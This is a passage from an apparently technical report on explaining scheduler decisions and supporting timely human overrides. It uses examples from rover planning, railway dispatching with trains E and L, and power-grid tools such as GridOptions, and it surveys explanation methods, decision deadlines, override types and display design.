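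Planners on Earth regard every activity they enter as mandatory, so they want to know why the scheduler left one out. The mission has a tool for this, Crosscheck, which shows the schedule as timelines and attaches a note to each activity left out.

Crosscheck first finds which higher-priority activity left no room for the one that failed. Suppose there are 16 higher-priority activities. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only the first 8, then adds the failed activity, which fits. It doesn't fit after the first 12, fits after the first 10, and doesn't fit after the first 11. The eleventh activity therefore took the last suitable place, which Crosscheck found in four runs instead of as many as 16. This method, called binary search, would go wrong if adding an activity made room for another. For instance, an activity that requires the drill to be stowed can't run until another activity has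 stowed it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the test includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

Next, Crosscheck works out when each constraint would allow the activity. If a constraint never allows it, that constraint alone explains the failure. Otherwise Crosscheck looks for pairs of constraints with no time in common, then groups of three, and so on. It stops at the smallest size that produces a conflict and reports every conflicting set of that size. In realistic plans it has never needed more than three constraints. Agrawal and colleagues mention a faster method, QuickXplain, but finding the sets was not what slowed the tool down.

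The planner can read in one note, for example, that a task's allowed start times never overlap with the times when the rover's radio activity permits the task. Planners can seldom change the radio rule, but they can often choose to widen the start times.

Energy needs a different kind of explanation because many small uses add up. If an activity would drain the battery below its minimum, removing any of several earlier activities might leave enough charge. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that has used energy up to the chosen time, with the largest amount first. In one published example, warming up the rover's drive system and its arm had used about 1.4 million watt-seconds, and the other eight items had used about 0.13 million in total. A planner who looked only for the most demanding scientific task would have missed both warm-ups. For peak power, the list includes only what is running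 at the chosen time. The developers acknowledge a flaw in the energy list, which is that it includes energy used before the battery was last full, even though that use did not contribute to the shortage.

Science planners tested the tool weekly during its development. According to Agrawal and colleagues, they could usually tell from the notes alone what to change. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people with no scheduling background, and they had to know that the scheduler works in order of priority. The developers report no measurements of speed or accuracy. However, most explanation tools have not reached daily operational use, and by 2021 the mission was using the scheduler and Crosscheck in its daily operations.

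A similar railway scheduler might place train E at 10:07 because of its priority and then find that train L cannot enter at 10:08. The minimal conflicting set would be correct, but a supervisor might conclude from it that L cannot go first, even though the scheduler never tried that order. The display should distinguish "impossible" from "impossible with the trains already placed".

The display should also show which scheduler run an explanation refers to. In its slides, JPL (2025), the laboratory where Crosscheck was developed, lists events that make the rover's onboard planner schedule again, including a failed activity, an activity that ends earlier or later than planned, and a timer. An explanation of the previous schedule may be out of date within minutes, as it would be for E and L if E lost more time after 09:51.

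### What would have to change

How a supervisor can use the answer to "what would have to change?" depends on whether the change is under their control. A supervisor can't control how late E is, so "L should go first if E is more than 8 minutes late" is a condition to watch for. Someone can usually change the weight that the scheduler gives to each train, although an override is still better for a single case. L would go first if a minute of its delay counted 1.3 times as much as a minute of E's, because the weighted delay from keeping the order would then be 7 + 9.1 = 16.1 instead of 14.

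Khan turns the search for a change into an optimisation problem of its own. Operators first list what they can change, such as the accepted cloud cover, the storage reserve or the hours of a ground station, and give each change a cost. The program looks for the cheapest combination that makes the order possible:

minimise Σ *w*ᵢ(|Δᵢ|), such that a schedule containing the order exists

Here Δᵢ is the change to item *i*, and *w*ᵢ converts its size into a cost. The operator might read that the order becomes possible if the cloud limit rises from 20% to 28%, or if a ground station adds a contact between 14:00 and 14:12. The program then solves the whole problem again to confirm that the change works. Khan describes this procedure but did not test the full version with costs.

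If no exact model exists, a program can learn from past cases which changes are likely to help. Tomaras, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *Trustworthy Scheduling for Big Data Applications*, do this for computing jobs that must finish by a deadline. Their software, X-Sched, uses a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict whether a job will finish in time. If the prediction is that it won't, X-Sched looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, such as adding two processor cores. It tries to offer several different options, each feasible and requiring few changes.

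This advice is a prediction based on past data, which can be misleading. In records from the Chinese company Alibaba, jobs with more processor cores took slightly longer on average. Tomaras and colleagues explain that users give more cores to heavier jobs. A model without data on how heavy each job was could predict that removing cores would speed it up. Tomaras and colleagues define completion time separately for each task, which should reduce this risk. A railway model would have the same problem if dispatchers had mostly given priority to trains already in trouble, because priority would then appear to cause delay.

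### Schedulers that learned from experience

A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning has a *policy*, a function that turns each state of the railway into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose choices depend on a large number of weights. A minimal conflicting set can still explain why the simulator or the interlocking rejected an unsafe action, but not why the policy made L wait when both orders were allowed.

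The display can state the reward used to train the policy, so the supervisor knows what the developers were aiming for. But the policy may have learned to do something else that happened to earn a high reward in the simulator. The reward is therefore weaker evidence of why the scheduler chose a plan than a solver's objective, which the solver optimises directly.

#### Which inputs counted?

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the decision. SHAP, a widely used method, takes these numbers from game theory. It begins with the model's average output and adds a contribution for each input until the sum equals the actual output:

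output = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose a policy gives "E first" an average score of 50. The score is 80 given only E's priority, 40 given only its lateness, and 60 given both. Priority adds 30 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 25. Lateness subtracts 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its contribution is −15. Adding both contributions to the average score gives 50 + 25 − 15 = 60, which is the score given both facts.

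The supervisor might then read "E goes first mainly because of its priority". The arithmetic behind this is exact, but the result depends on what "not knowing" an input means. In practice, the method replaces the missing value with values from other cases, and usually assumes that the inputs are independent. It may therefore run the policy on an impossible case, such as a train that is 30 minutes late but exactly where the timetable would have it. The policy's output for that case doesn't show how it handles real trains.

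A quicker method, *Input × Gradient*, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with that input, so any input with a value of zero gets a contribution of zero. L is 0 minutes late at 09:51, so its punctuality would appear to have played no part, even if the decision would have changed had L been slightly late.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) applied Input × Gradient and a version of SHAP to a learned factory scheduler. They concluded that explanation methods typically link inputs to outputs without showing causes, and often produce claims that nobody could prove wrong. They propose first writing hypotheses based on what planners know, what the agent was rewarded for and statistics about the production data. The hypotheses are in plain language, so planners can also read the ones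 that survive testing. For E and L, one hypothesis could be "the later E is, the less the policy favours E".

This makes the explanations easier to check, but agreement with experts shows only that an explanation is plausible. A faulty method can produce an explanation that experts like, and if an explanation surprises them, either the policy or the explanation could be at fault. A plausible explanation may still not be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the policy reaches its decision. The direct way to test faithfulness is to change the supposedly important input and see whether the decision changes.

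#### Heat maps that looked like reasons

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran such tests on *saliency maps*, which are heat maps that mark the parts of an image to which a neural network's output is most sensitive. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers on game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

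Atrey and colleagues then changed the state of two Atari games and watched both the maps and the agents. In Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball. A gap in the wall often lights up on the map, and people have taken this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the wall sideways, the gap lit up less in some positions and more in others. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps in general, the position should have made little difference.

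In Amidar, a corridor-chase game, the saliency map often highlighted the on-screen score. When Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, to differing degrees, but the maps hardly changed. Nobody could have worked out from the maps how the agent used the score. Measurements also showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map, and moving the enemies made no clear difference either, although the maps had suggested that the agent paid more attention to nearby enemies.

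Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their tests covered two games and one kind of agent, and a railway scheduler would probably receive tables of train data instead of images. The objection still applies to a screen that colours E's priority red and leaves the supervisor to explain the plan from that, since most people would come up with an explanation.

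#### Testing the policy on a changed state

A *counterfactual state* is a slightly altered situation in which the policy would act differently. Mussi and colleagues describe research that generates such states as images for game-playing agents. For E and L, it could be the same railway with E 9 minutes late instead of 7, in which case the policy would send L first.

The claim is easy to check by running the policy on the altered state. Such a test shows what the policy would do, not what happened inside it, but a series of tests can reveal what its decisions depend on. If the policy reverses the order when E's delay passes 8 minutes, its behaviour fits the aim of minimising train-minutes. If it also reverses the order when someone changes only E's train number, it has learned a pattern irrelevant to good dispatching. A single generated example would not show this, since there may be many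 altered states and the program selects which one to display.

The altered state has to be possible. A train that is 9 minutes late at 09:51 is also further west than one that is 7 minutes late, so the test must move the train as well as change its delay. Similarly, in their work on games, Atrey and colleagues altered the game itself instead of painting over parts of the picture, because a network may respond unpredictably to images the game could never produce.

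#### Showing what the action will do

Other tools for power grids mark the parts of the network that need attention and forecast the effects of the agent's action. On the railway, the forecast could be "L will be 7 minutes late and will recover at the terminus". A supervisor can compare this forecast with another one now and with what actually happens later.

The forecast is probably the most useful of these methods for deciding whether to accept an action, but it explains the policy least. It can justify the action in this case without showing that the policy will choose well in the next one. A policy that reacted to E's train number could still have made a good choice here, and the forecast would look equally good, but the same reaction could lead to a bad decision on another day.

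| Method | What the supervisor learns | How to test it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs seemed to matter | Change those inputs and run the policy again | Inputs that matter only in combination, or that happen to be zero |
| Saliency map | Where the network's output is sensitive | Change the situation and compare the maps with the behaviour | What the network uses that region for |
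| Counterfactual state | A situation in which the policy would act differently | Run the policy on that situation | Other changes that would have the same effect |
| Forecast consequences | What the action is expected to do | Compare it with later events | Why the policy chose the action |

Research since 2019 has made such explanations easier to test, but has not made a neural network's reasons readable. Fischer and colleagues added hypotheses that the evidence can contradict. In 2024, the AI4REALNET project set out to adapt attribution methods to agents that control power grids and to measure how faithful and stable the resulting explanations are. Mussi and colleagues observed at the time that most explanation methods had been developed for tasks such as image classification, and that the contrastive methods for planning and control each worked with only one type of model. Khan's certificates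 avoid the problem, but only for schedulers with an explicit model that can be queried.

A display for a learned scheduler can still answer a "why not" question by reporting tests instead of reasons:

> The policy makes L wait for E. In simulation at 09:51, it made the same choice when E was 5, 6, 7 or 8 minutes late, and let L go first when E was 9 minutes late. Under this plan, both trains are forecast to run 7 minutes late. If L went first, E would be forecast to run 16 minutes late and L on time.

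## Comparing alternatives and overriding in time

After reading why express E goes first, the supervisor may still prefer to let local train L go first. Changing the order takes time, so the display has to show the latest minute at which the supervisor can still choose to do so.

### The latest time to decide

Power grid operators face the same kind of limit. In their 2025 article, Mussi and colleagues define the Last Time To Decide as the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before its deadline:

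latest time to decide = deadline − time needed to carry out the action

L is due to enter the single-track section at 10:08. If setting its route and notifying the people involved takes 3 minutes, the supervisor must decide by 10:05. E is forecast to arrive at 10:07, so the supervisor must decide before knowing whether the forecast is right.

Waiting for confirmation makes the alternative worse. Suppose the supervisor decides *t* minutes after 10:05. L then enters *t* minutes late and E enters 16 + *t* minutes late, for a total of 16 + 2*t* train-minutes. Keeping the order costs 2*d* if E is *d* minutes late, so letting L go first is better only if

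*d* > 8 + *t*

A supervisor who waits to see E arrive has in effect chosen to keep the order, and each minute of hesitation raises the break-even point by a minute. At 10:05, E has to be more than 8 minutes late to justify the change, and at 10:07 more than 10. If E is 9 minutes late and the supervisor waits until 10:07 before sending L first, the trains lose 20 train-minutes between them, instead of the 18 they would have lost in the original order.

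The supervisor can still use information that arrives before 10:05. If E is due to pass a signal at 10:00 but passes it at 10:02, E will probably reach the section at 10:09, and the supervisor has three minutes left to let L go first. The display could therefore read "next report on E expected at 10:00, decide by 10:05".

A display that lists several options should show a deadline for each, because the deadlines can differ. The supervisor might want L to wait at its last station, where passengers could get off, instead of at the signal. If L leaves that station at 10:01 and reaching the driver takes 2 minutes, the supervisor has to decide by 09:59. Grid operators plan some actions in advance because they take a long time to prepare, and keep faster ones for when a problem appears. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes. If changing a power plant's output takes 15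 minutes, the operator has 5 minutes to choose that option. If the operator can instead relieve the line by switching, which takes 2 minutes, there are 18 minutes to decide.

The 3 minutes for L are also an estimate. In Deutsche Bahn's pilot, the dispatcher had to telephone the signal setter, and a busy line could lengthen L to 5 minutes and move the deadline from 10:05 to 10:03. The supervisor needs time to think too. If the software takes 60 seconds to calculate an alternative, a supervisor who requests one at 10:04 gets it at 10:05, the original deadline, and has no time to read it.

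### If nobody acts

A deadline is of little use unless the supervisor knows what happens when it passes. An assistant would leave the order to the local rule, but an automated scheduler would carry out its own plan:

> If nobody acts by 10:05, the scheduler will request E's route. Both trains are then forecast to be 7 minutes late.

Some automated decisions leave people no opportunity to object beforehand. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has an AI tool that determines how much control energy (reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) the grid needs and activates it automatically (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators regularly check the results, but these checks can only improve later decisions. A railway display should make clear when a conflict has appeared too late to act on. A message such as "Too late to change the order" is more helpful than a button that no longer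 works.

Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, draw lessons from automatic route setting, which sets train routes in place of a signaller. They say that the automation's decisions must be effective, and that signallers must understand what it is about to do and why, and have enough time to intervene when a decision is poor. Where these conditions were not met, signallers were reluctant to work with the automation, and some turned it off.

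A signaller who cannot stop a bad decision after seeing it has to anticipate it, which means watching every train the automation handles, so doing the work by hand may seem easier. But turning the automation off can make the service very difficult to run if designers assumed it would be running when they planned the workstation or the timetable.

Golightly and Dadashi base this account on observations and experiments that Balfe and colleagues published in 2012. They do not report how often signallers turned the automation off, or how much of the problem was lack of time rather than poor decisions. A visible deadline would help only with the lack of time.

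### Four ways to override

Switching the scheduler off is only one way to override it, and usually affects far more than the supervisor wants to change.

| Override | Scope | How long it lasts | Forecast effect to show | What the next calculation may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one decision | The order of E and L at this section | Until both trains have left the section | E 16 minutes late, L on time | Put E first again, unless the scheduler has stored the rejection |
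| Change one constraint | Every decision that the constraint affects | Until a stated time or the end of a trip | Every decision that would change | Keep the constraint but move other trains, or find no plan at all |
| Take over an area | All trains inside a marked boundary | Until the supervisor hands the area back | Trains due to arrive, and decisions the supervisor will have to make | Leave the area alone but change when trains reach it |
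| Switch the scheduler off | Everything it controls | Until someone restarts it | All decisions that people will have to make | Nothing until the restart, then possibly revise the whole plan |

Rejecting a decision and changing a constraint can have the same effect at first but different effects later. Suppose the supervisor requires L to enter the section no more than 3 minutes late. Putting E first would make L 7 minutes late, so the scheduler has to let L go first. If L then loses 5 minutes before reaching the section, no plan can meet the requirement, and the scheduler may stop producing plans. If the supervisor had only rejected the decision to put E first, the scheduler could still have planned for L to enter later. The display should show this difference before the supervisor confirms the change.

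Taking over an area affects colleagues as well as the software. Golightly and Dadashi cite the principle that when people and automation cooperate, each side may have to signal explicitly that it is suspending its part in the work. The boundary should therefore appear on neighbouring supervisors' screens too, with the name of the person in control. Before the supervisor hands the area back, the display should show the scheduler's first plan for it, since that plan might immediately reverse an order the supervisor has just set.

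A supervisor who is about to switch off all automated scheduling should see the resulting workload, for example "9 decisions due in the next 30 minutes". It also helps if the scheduler keeps planning in the background without acting. The supervisor can then compare its plans with what is happening and judge when to turn it back on.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an intervention should end after a certain time or event, and that people should clearly see the automation resume. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently. He gives the example of a truck's brake assistant, which may brake unnecessarily when cars merge closely in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that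 interrupts the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again. A similar button might have helped the analyst in 2003 who went to lunch without restarting the state estimator's trigger.

Herrmann also ranks interventions by how much planning they require. Rejecting a decision needs the least. Changing a rule or threshold needs more, because people have to anticipate its effects, and changing several interdependent processes needs the most. He derived this ranking from theory and did not test it in experiments, but it suggests matching the intervention to the time available. With two minutes left, a supervisor can reject a decision but should probably not rewrite the priorities. If supervisors make the same override every morning, someone should change the configuration when there is time to plan. To notice such a pattern, they need a record of each override and the reason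 for it.

### Keeping an override in force

Suppose the supervisor rejects "E first" at 09:56 and the scheduler recalculates at 09:57. The trains and the objective have not changed, so putting E first still gives a total of 14 train-minutes instead of 16, and the scheduler chooses it again. To prevent this, the rejection has to be added to the model as a constraint that E may enter no earlier than 8 minutes after L.

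The constraint may then outlast its usefulness. Suppose that at 10:01 the forecast for L slips by 5 minutes, to 10:13. If L still goes first, E cannot enter until 10:21, and the total is 5 + 21 = 26 train-minutes. If E went first instead, L would enter at 10:15 and the total would be 14. The override now adds 12 train-minutes to the total, up from 2 when the supervisor made it.

The scheduler should not cancel the override by itself, because the supervisor may have had a reason that is not in the data, such as a sick passenger on L. It should not keep quiet about the new cost either. The display could read:

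> Your order "L before E" (09:56) now adds 12 train-minutes of delay instead of 2, because L is running 5 minutes late. The order applies until both trains have left the section. E can enter at 10:07 if you withdraw the order by 10:04.

### One recommendation or several options

A supervisor can read a single recommendation quickly. But rejecting it means finding a replacement before the deadline, so the supervisor may accept a doubtful plan because there is no other. Showing several options avoids this problem, but comparing them takes longer.

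Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a form of decision support called *evaluative AI*. The software does not have to recommend anything. It can help people discard unlikely options or think of new ones, and they choose which to examine. For each of these, the software then provides evidence for and against, possibly in comparison with another option. At 09:51, the evidence for E and L could look like this:

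| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order | 14 train-minutes if the forecast is right, and L can recover at the terminus | Both trains are 7 minutes late, and the advantage disappears if E loses another minute |
| L first | L is on time, and the total stays at 16 train-minutes if E slips to 10:09 | E is 16 minutes late, and someone has to act by 10:05 |

Experiments on this approach have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) ran two behavioural experiments comparing it with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People decided more accurately with evidence for each hypothesis than with recommendations, and were less likely to follow bad advice, though slightly more likely to reject good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants saw the evidence only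 if they asked for it, which may be one reason they made limited use of it. A display for dispatchers should therefore probably show the main evidence without requiring a click.

The time available limits how many options are useful. If reading one takes 20 seconds, a supervisor who opens the conflict at 10:04, a minute before the deadline, can read three. Those three should differ in substance. Three plans that all put E first and differ only in L's speed would take the whole minute to read without offering a choice about the order.

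### GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses a form of evaluative AI in its control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool* how it helps operators prevent overloaded lines the next day. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the grid where new solar parks have created unfamiliar flows. Lines in a substation connect to shared conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation electrically and sends current along different lines. This is much cheaper than paying power plants to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous.

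GridOptions calls a plan for the whole day a *strategy*. It specifies how the substations are connected at each time step, and the program generates strategies in five steps:

1. It makes a fast, approximate calculation of the flows for every permitted configuration and time step, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service. A configuration may have at most three open couplers, and the program excludes those in which a single failure would isolate part of the grid.
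2. It selects configurations that stay within the limits for as long as possible, while making sure that several are available at every time of day.
3. It searches for the sequence of configurations with the lowest total cost. The cost combines line loading in normal operation, loading after a failure, how often operators have to switch, how much they have to switch each time, and how many couplers are open. The program repeats the search with many different weights, so some strategies favour low loading and others favour little switching.
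4. It groups similar strategies by the substations they use and picks the best in each group for each objective, along with a few others. This leaves about 20 to 30 strategies.
5. It recalculates the flows for these with the more exact simulator that operators already use.

The operator sees a table with a block of rows for each strategy and a column for each time step. The rows show the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The default strategy keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is safe. In one published example, this strategy left lines overloaded for many hours if a failure occurred, while an alternative that switched two substations in the morning removed all but one of these overloads. The operator can open a table of individual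 lines to find the remaining overload, and a drawing to see which switches to change.

According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. That would bring a line at 105% of its limit back under it, but not one at 130%. The figure comes from the developers, who left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article.

Calculating a new set of strategies every day took a long time, and operators would have had to understand each one thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, and the program recalculates only the flows for those strategies each day. Developers search for better strategies separately and update the list perhaps once a month, after discussing the candidates with operators. TenneT gave up some potentially better strategies so that operators would know the ones they had.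 Dispatchers could also use a short list of familiar responses for each junction, though a short list is more likely to lack a good response to an unusual disruption.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) later tested the tool with all eight of its users, senior operators who each went through 11 small tasks. Four completed them all without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Trust was moderate, at 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated the workload as minimal and scored usability at 92 out of 100. The researchers had chosen two of those three for their excellent results in the tasks, so the ratings are weak evidence about less proficient users. None of the tests included a poor strategy or a stressful situation, so it remains unknown whether operators would notice bad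 advice in time.

The operators in that study could choose among calculated results but could not ask for a new strategy. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes this support as one-directional and argues for tools that exchange proposals with operators. He also notes that operators who react to congestion instead of preventing it have less time to optimise and must accept less favourable outcomes. GridOptions avoids much of this pressure by running the evening before. Its users could wait about an hour for results, but results that late would be useless to the supervisor of E and L. Similar tools are still rare in practice. The British system operator NESO found that trials were promising but that current solutions remained in test environments or gave only limited support in control rooms.

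### Replanning on the graph in Sweden

A dispatcher can also create the alternative directly instead of choosing from a list. Sweden's STEG lets dispatchers replan trains on an electronic time-distance graph, the same view that shows the conflict. To let L go first, a dispatcher would leave L's line at 10:08 and move E's to 10:16, so that the two no longer cross in the single-track section. Golightly and Dadashi point out that an interactive graph can also show colleagues the proposed plan, which people otherwise often pass on in pieces by telephone.

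Josyula's *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management* (2024) reports that control centres in Boden, Stockholm and Norrköping used STEG or the related MULTI-STEG, while dispatchers in Malmö still drew changes by pen on printed graphs. Even with STEG, dispatchers had to resolve conflicts themselves, often with only about a minute to analyse alternatives.

Under such pressure, Swedish dispatchers often follow the national guideline to give on-time trains priority. This would let L go first, which is better only if E is more than 8 minutes late. Josyula attributes the habit partly to the lack of tools that show the alternatives in real time, and argues that the habit leaves potentially better plans unexamined.

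Josyula's project developed a model that recommends which train should have priority. One diagram shows how its advice might appear to a dispatcher: 64% confidence for train A and 36% for train B. The model learned from the choices an existing rescheduling program made in 18,000 simulated disturbances, so the percentages reflect how well each answer fits those choices, not how much delay it would cause.

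### Trying changes before making them

When a plan allows hundreds of possible changes, finding the promising ones takes effort. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (Zajic, Hechtl and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this problem for traction units (locomotives and other powered rail vehicles). The team worked with an Austrian railway to build a tool for improving weekly plans. If two equivalent units are at the same station at the same time, they can swap the rest of their schedules. A swap can stop a delay from spreading, for instance when the late unit takes over a schedule with a longer wait before its next departure.

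The tool simulates each available swap and guides planners to the useful ones in three stages. An overview of the week marks each possible swap location with circles, blue for an improvement and orange for a deterioration. Larger, darker circles mean a larger effect. When planners move to a location, they see the units that could swap, with the most promising in the largest type. Clicking on the location shows how each swap would affect delay, maintenance opportunities and distance travelled, for each unit and in total. Planners can then see when one unit gains ten minutes and the other loses ten, which the total would show as zero.

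This detail matters because planners may have good reasons to reject the top-ranked option. In one case, they accepted a swap that added 3 minutes of delay because it kept two units coupled and avoided an unnecessary locomotive exchange. In another, a swap gave a maintenance opportunity to a unit that had none and took one from a unit that had two.

After each swap, the tool recalculates the plan, simulates it again and adds it to a history drawn as a tree. Planners can return to any earlier plan and start a new branch without losing the others. The guidance covers only the next swap, so it can miss a poor first swap that would make a very good second one possible. Zajic and colleagues found satisfactory plans within two or three swaps in their examples, which came from one group of 15 units. The assessment reflects the experience of two experts, and no one from outside the team took part.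 The experts considered the time savings significant, but nobody measured them.

Weekly planners can go back to any earlier plan because no train has moved yet. In live operation, the history would need to show when each earlier plan stops being possible. At 10:04, the supervisor could return to a plan in which L enters at 10:08. At 10:06, the closest plan still possible has L entering at 10:09 and E at 10:17, for a total of 18 train-minutes, and the display should offer that plan instead of the original.

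## Arranging the information on the screen

By 10:05, when the supervisor has to decide whether local train L goes first, the screen could have shown two measures of lateness, the age of the last report, a range for express E's arrival, the reason for the plan, the drawbacks of the alternative and a deadline. All of this is useful, but a supervisor who read it all for every conflict would have little time left to act. Designers therefore have to choose what to show, when to show it and in what form.

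### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out what an interface should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory, with robots and other military software in mind, but their model fits a scheduler well.

| Level | What the display shows | E and L at 09:51 |
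|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's state, goal and intended action | Automatic mode, least total delay. E enters at 10:07, and L waits until 10:15 |
| 2 | Its reasons, including the constraints it respects | Only one train can use the section. L first would cost 16 train-minutes instead of 14 |
| 3 | The outcome it forecasts, and how uncertain that is | Both trains 7 minutes late. E may enter at any time from 10:05 to 10:09, and L first is better after 10:08 |

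In a later summary, Chen, Barnes and colleagues describe the levels as the software's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. The levels are numbered by kind of information, not by importance. A designer who put level 1 on the main screen and level 3 in a submenu would hide that E is only a minute from the break-even point, which is the fact most likely to change the supervisor's mind.

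Showing a level doesn't guarantee that anyone takes it in. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) treat transparency as something a designer can control, whereas the user's awareness also depends on timing, attention and the other demands of the task. A supervisor on the phone at 09:51 may miss all three levels.

### What the software knows about the supervisor

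Chen's model covers what the person needs to know about the machine. In 2013, Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed a model that also covers the information the machine has about the person. In Lyons's model, a robot shows its purpose, its task, how it analyses a situation and what information it has about its surroundings. It also shows what information it has about how the work is divided and about the person's condition, such as stress or workload.

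For E and L, the division of work matters more. Suppose the supervisor opens the message about the conflict at 09:52 and then turns to another problem. If the scheduler treats an opened message as a reviewed one, it may stop drawing attention to the conflict even though nobody has made a decision. A line reading "opened 09:52, no decision yet" shows the supervisor, and any colleague who takes over the desk, what the software has recorded.

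Estimating a person's condition is harder. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes research that combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, so that a machine can detect difficulties and adapt. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of detail in real time, using signs of awareness such as where the user is looking.

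Such an estimate may be wrong, and a screen that hides detail when its user seems overloaded could hide it just when the user needs it to resolve a difficult conflict. People who know the usual layout also take longer to search a rearranged screen. The number of open decisions and the time left for each are more reliable signs of pressure in a dispatching centre, and measuring them doesn't require anyone to wear a sensor. If the software hides something because of an estimate, the supervisor should be able to see that it has done so and bring the information back.

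### Drawing the limits on action

Both models start from the software, so they can leave out options that the software never considered. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, starts from the work instead. They were concerned with industrial plants, where the most dangerous events are often ones that designers didn't anticipate and procedures don't cover. An operator facing such an event still has to respect the limits of the plant, so Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should show those limits.

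The designer first analyses the work domain at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For the single-track section, a short version could be:

| Level | Single-track section |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Passengers arrive safely and on time |
| Principles and priorities | Trains stay apart, and total delay stays low |
| General functions | Crossing the section, waiting, letting an oncoming train pass |
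| What the equipment can do | Trains cross in 6 minutes, and signals can hold them at either end |
| Physical form and place | One track, with E to the west and L to the east |

The entries above any entry in the table give the reason for it, and those below show how it happens. L waits at the eastern end to keep the trains apart, and a signal there makes this possible. The scheduler does not appear in any of these entries. In their 2025 article, Mussi and colleagues describe the result of such an analysis as a safe envelope for action, which at first applies whether a person or a machine is acting. Designers add the limits of the particular people and machines later.

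The next step is to draw the envelope. Imagine a chart with E's entry time on the horizontal axis and L's on the vertical one. The two entries must be at least 8 minutes apart, so a diagonal band across the chart is forbidden. E cannot enter before 10:07, nor L before 10:08. Two areas remain, one for each order, and the best point in each is its lower left corner:

- E at 10:07 and L at 10:15, for 14 train-minutes of delay
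- E at 10:16 and L at 10:08, for 16 train-minutes of delay

If E slips to 10:09, the first corner moves to 10:09 and 10:17 while the second stays where it is, and the supervisor can see that the second is now better. There is also a deadline, because a change takes 3 minutes to carry out. From 10:05 onwards, the second corner moves up and to the right by a minute for every minute that nobody acts.

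This chart works for two trains, but a third would need a third axis. The time-distance graph can show the same limits for a whole line. With E entering at 10:07, L must not enter between 09:59 and 10:15, and the graph could shade that period at the eastern end of the section. L is due there at 10:08, inside the shading. If the supervisor drags E's line to 10:16, the shading moves to 10:08–10:24, and L can enter at 10:08 as planned, just as the shading begins. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built comparable displays for air traffic control. The displays mark the headings and speeds that would bring a selected aircraft too close to another one, and the controller can choose any of the others.

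### The work's limits and the software's reasons

The shading shows that L could go first, but not what the scheduler will do, when it will act or what it minimises. The supervisor can learn those things from the scheduler's reasons, but these describe the railway only as it appears in the scheduler's data.

Suppose a signaller has unlocked the points at the eastern end, but the scheduler's data still list them as locked. If the supervisor asked why L isn't going first, the scheduler's explanation would be that the points are locked. This would accurately describe its reasoning, so asking again wouldn't reveal the error. A graph that takes its limits directly from the interlocking would show the way as free, and the supervisor would notice the contradiction. If the graph took its limits from the scheduler's data, it would repeat the error, and its agreement with the explanation would be misleading.

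A limits display has a similar weakness, since it shows only the limits that somebody has modelled and that a sensor or record supplies. An area that looks free may contain a broken-down train that nobody has reported. Many railway limits are also rules or priorities rather than physical facts. The display should distinguish a guideline that on-time trains go first from a physical limit, such as a stretch of track that two trains can't share, because a supervisor may have good reason to depart from the guideline.

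Mussi and colleagues suggest using explanations to build the operator's mental model of how a situation works, and constantly updating the information that changes. The 8-minute separation is the same every day, so a supervisor can learn the reason for it once, in training. E's position changes, so it needs to be on the screen all the time.

The two kinds of display are easy to combine. The graph can show the limits and the scheduler's plan within them, with the reason available beside it. The supervisor can then see that the plan is feasible, that another plan exists, and how far apart the two are.

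### Attention as a budget

In layered disclosure, the screen shows a short alert for each conflict, and the supervisor chooses which details to open. Suppose a supervisor deals with 12 conflicts in an hour, and each takes 10 seconds to read as an alert and another 90 seconds to study in detail. Reading everything would take 20 minutes. Reading every alert but opening the details of only three would take six and a half minutes, which leaves more time for telephone calls and for watching the traffic.

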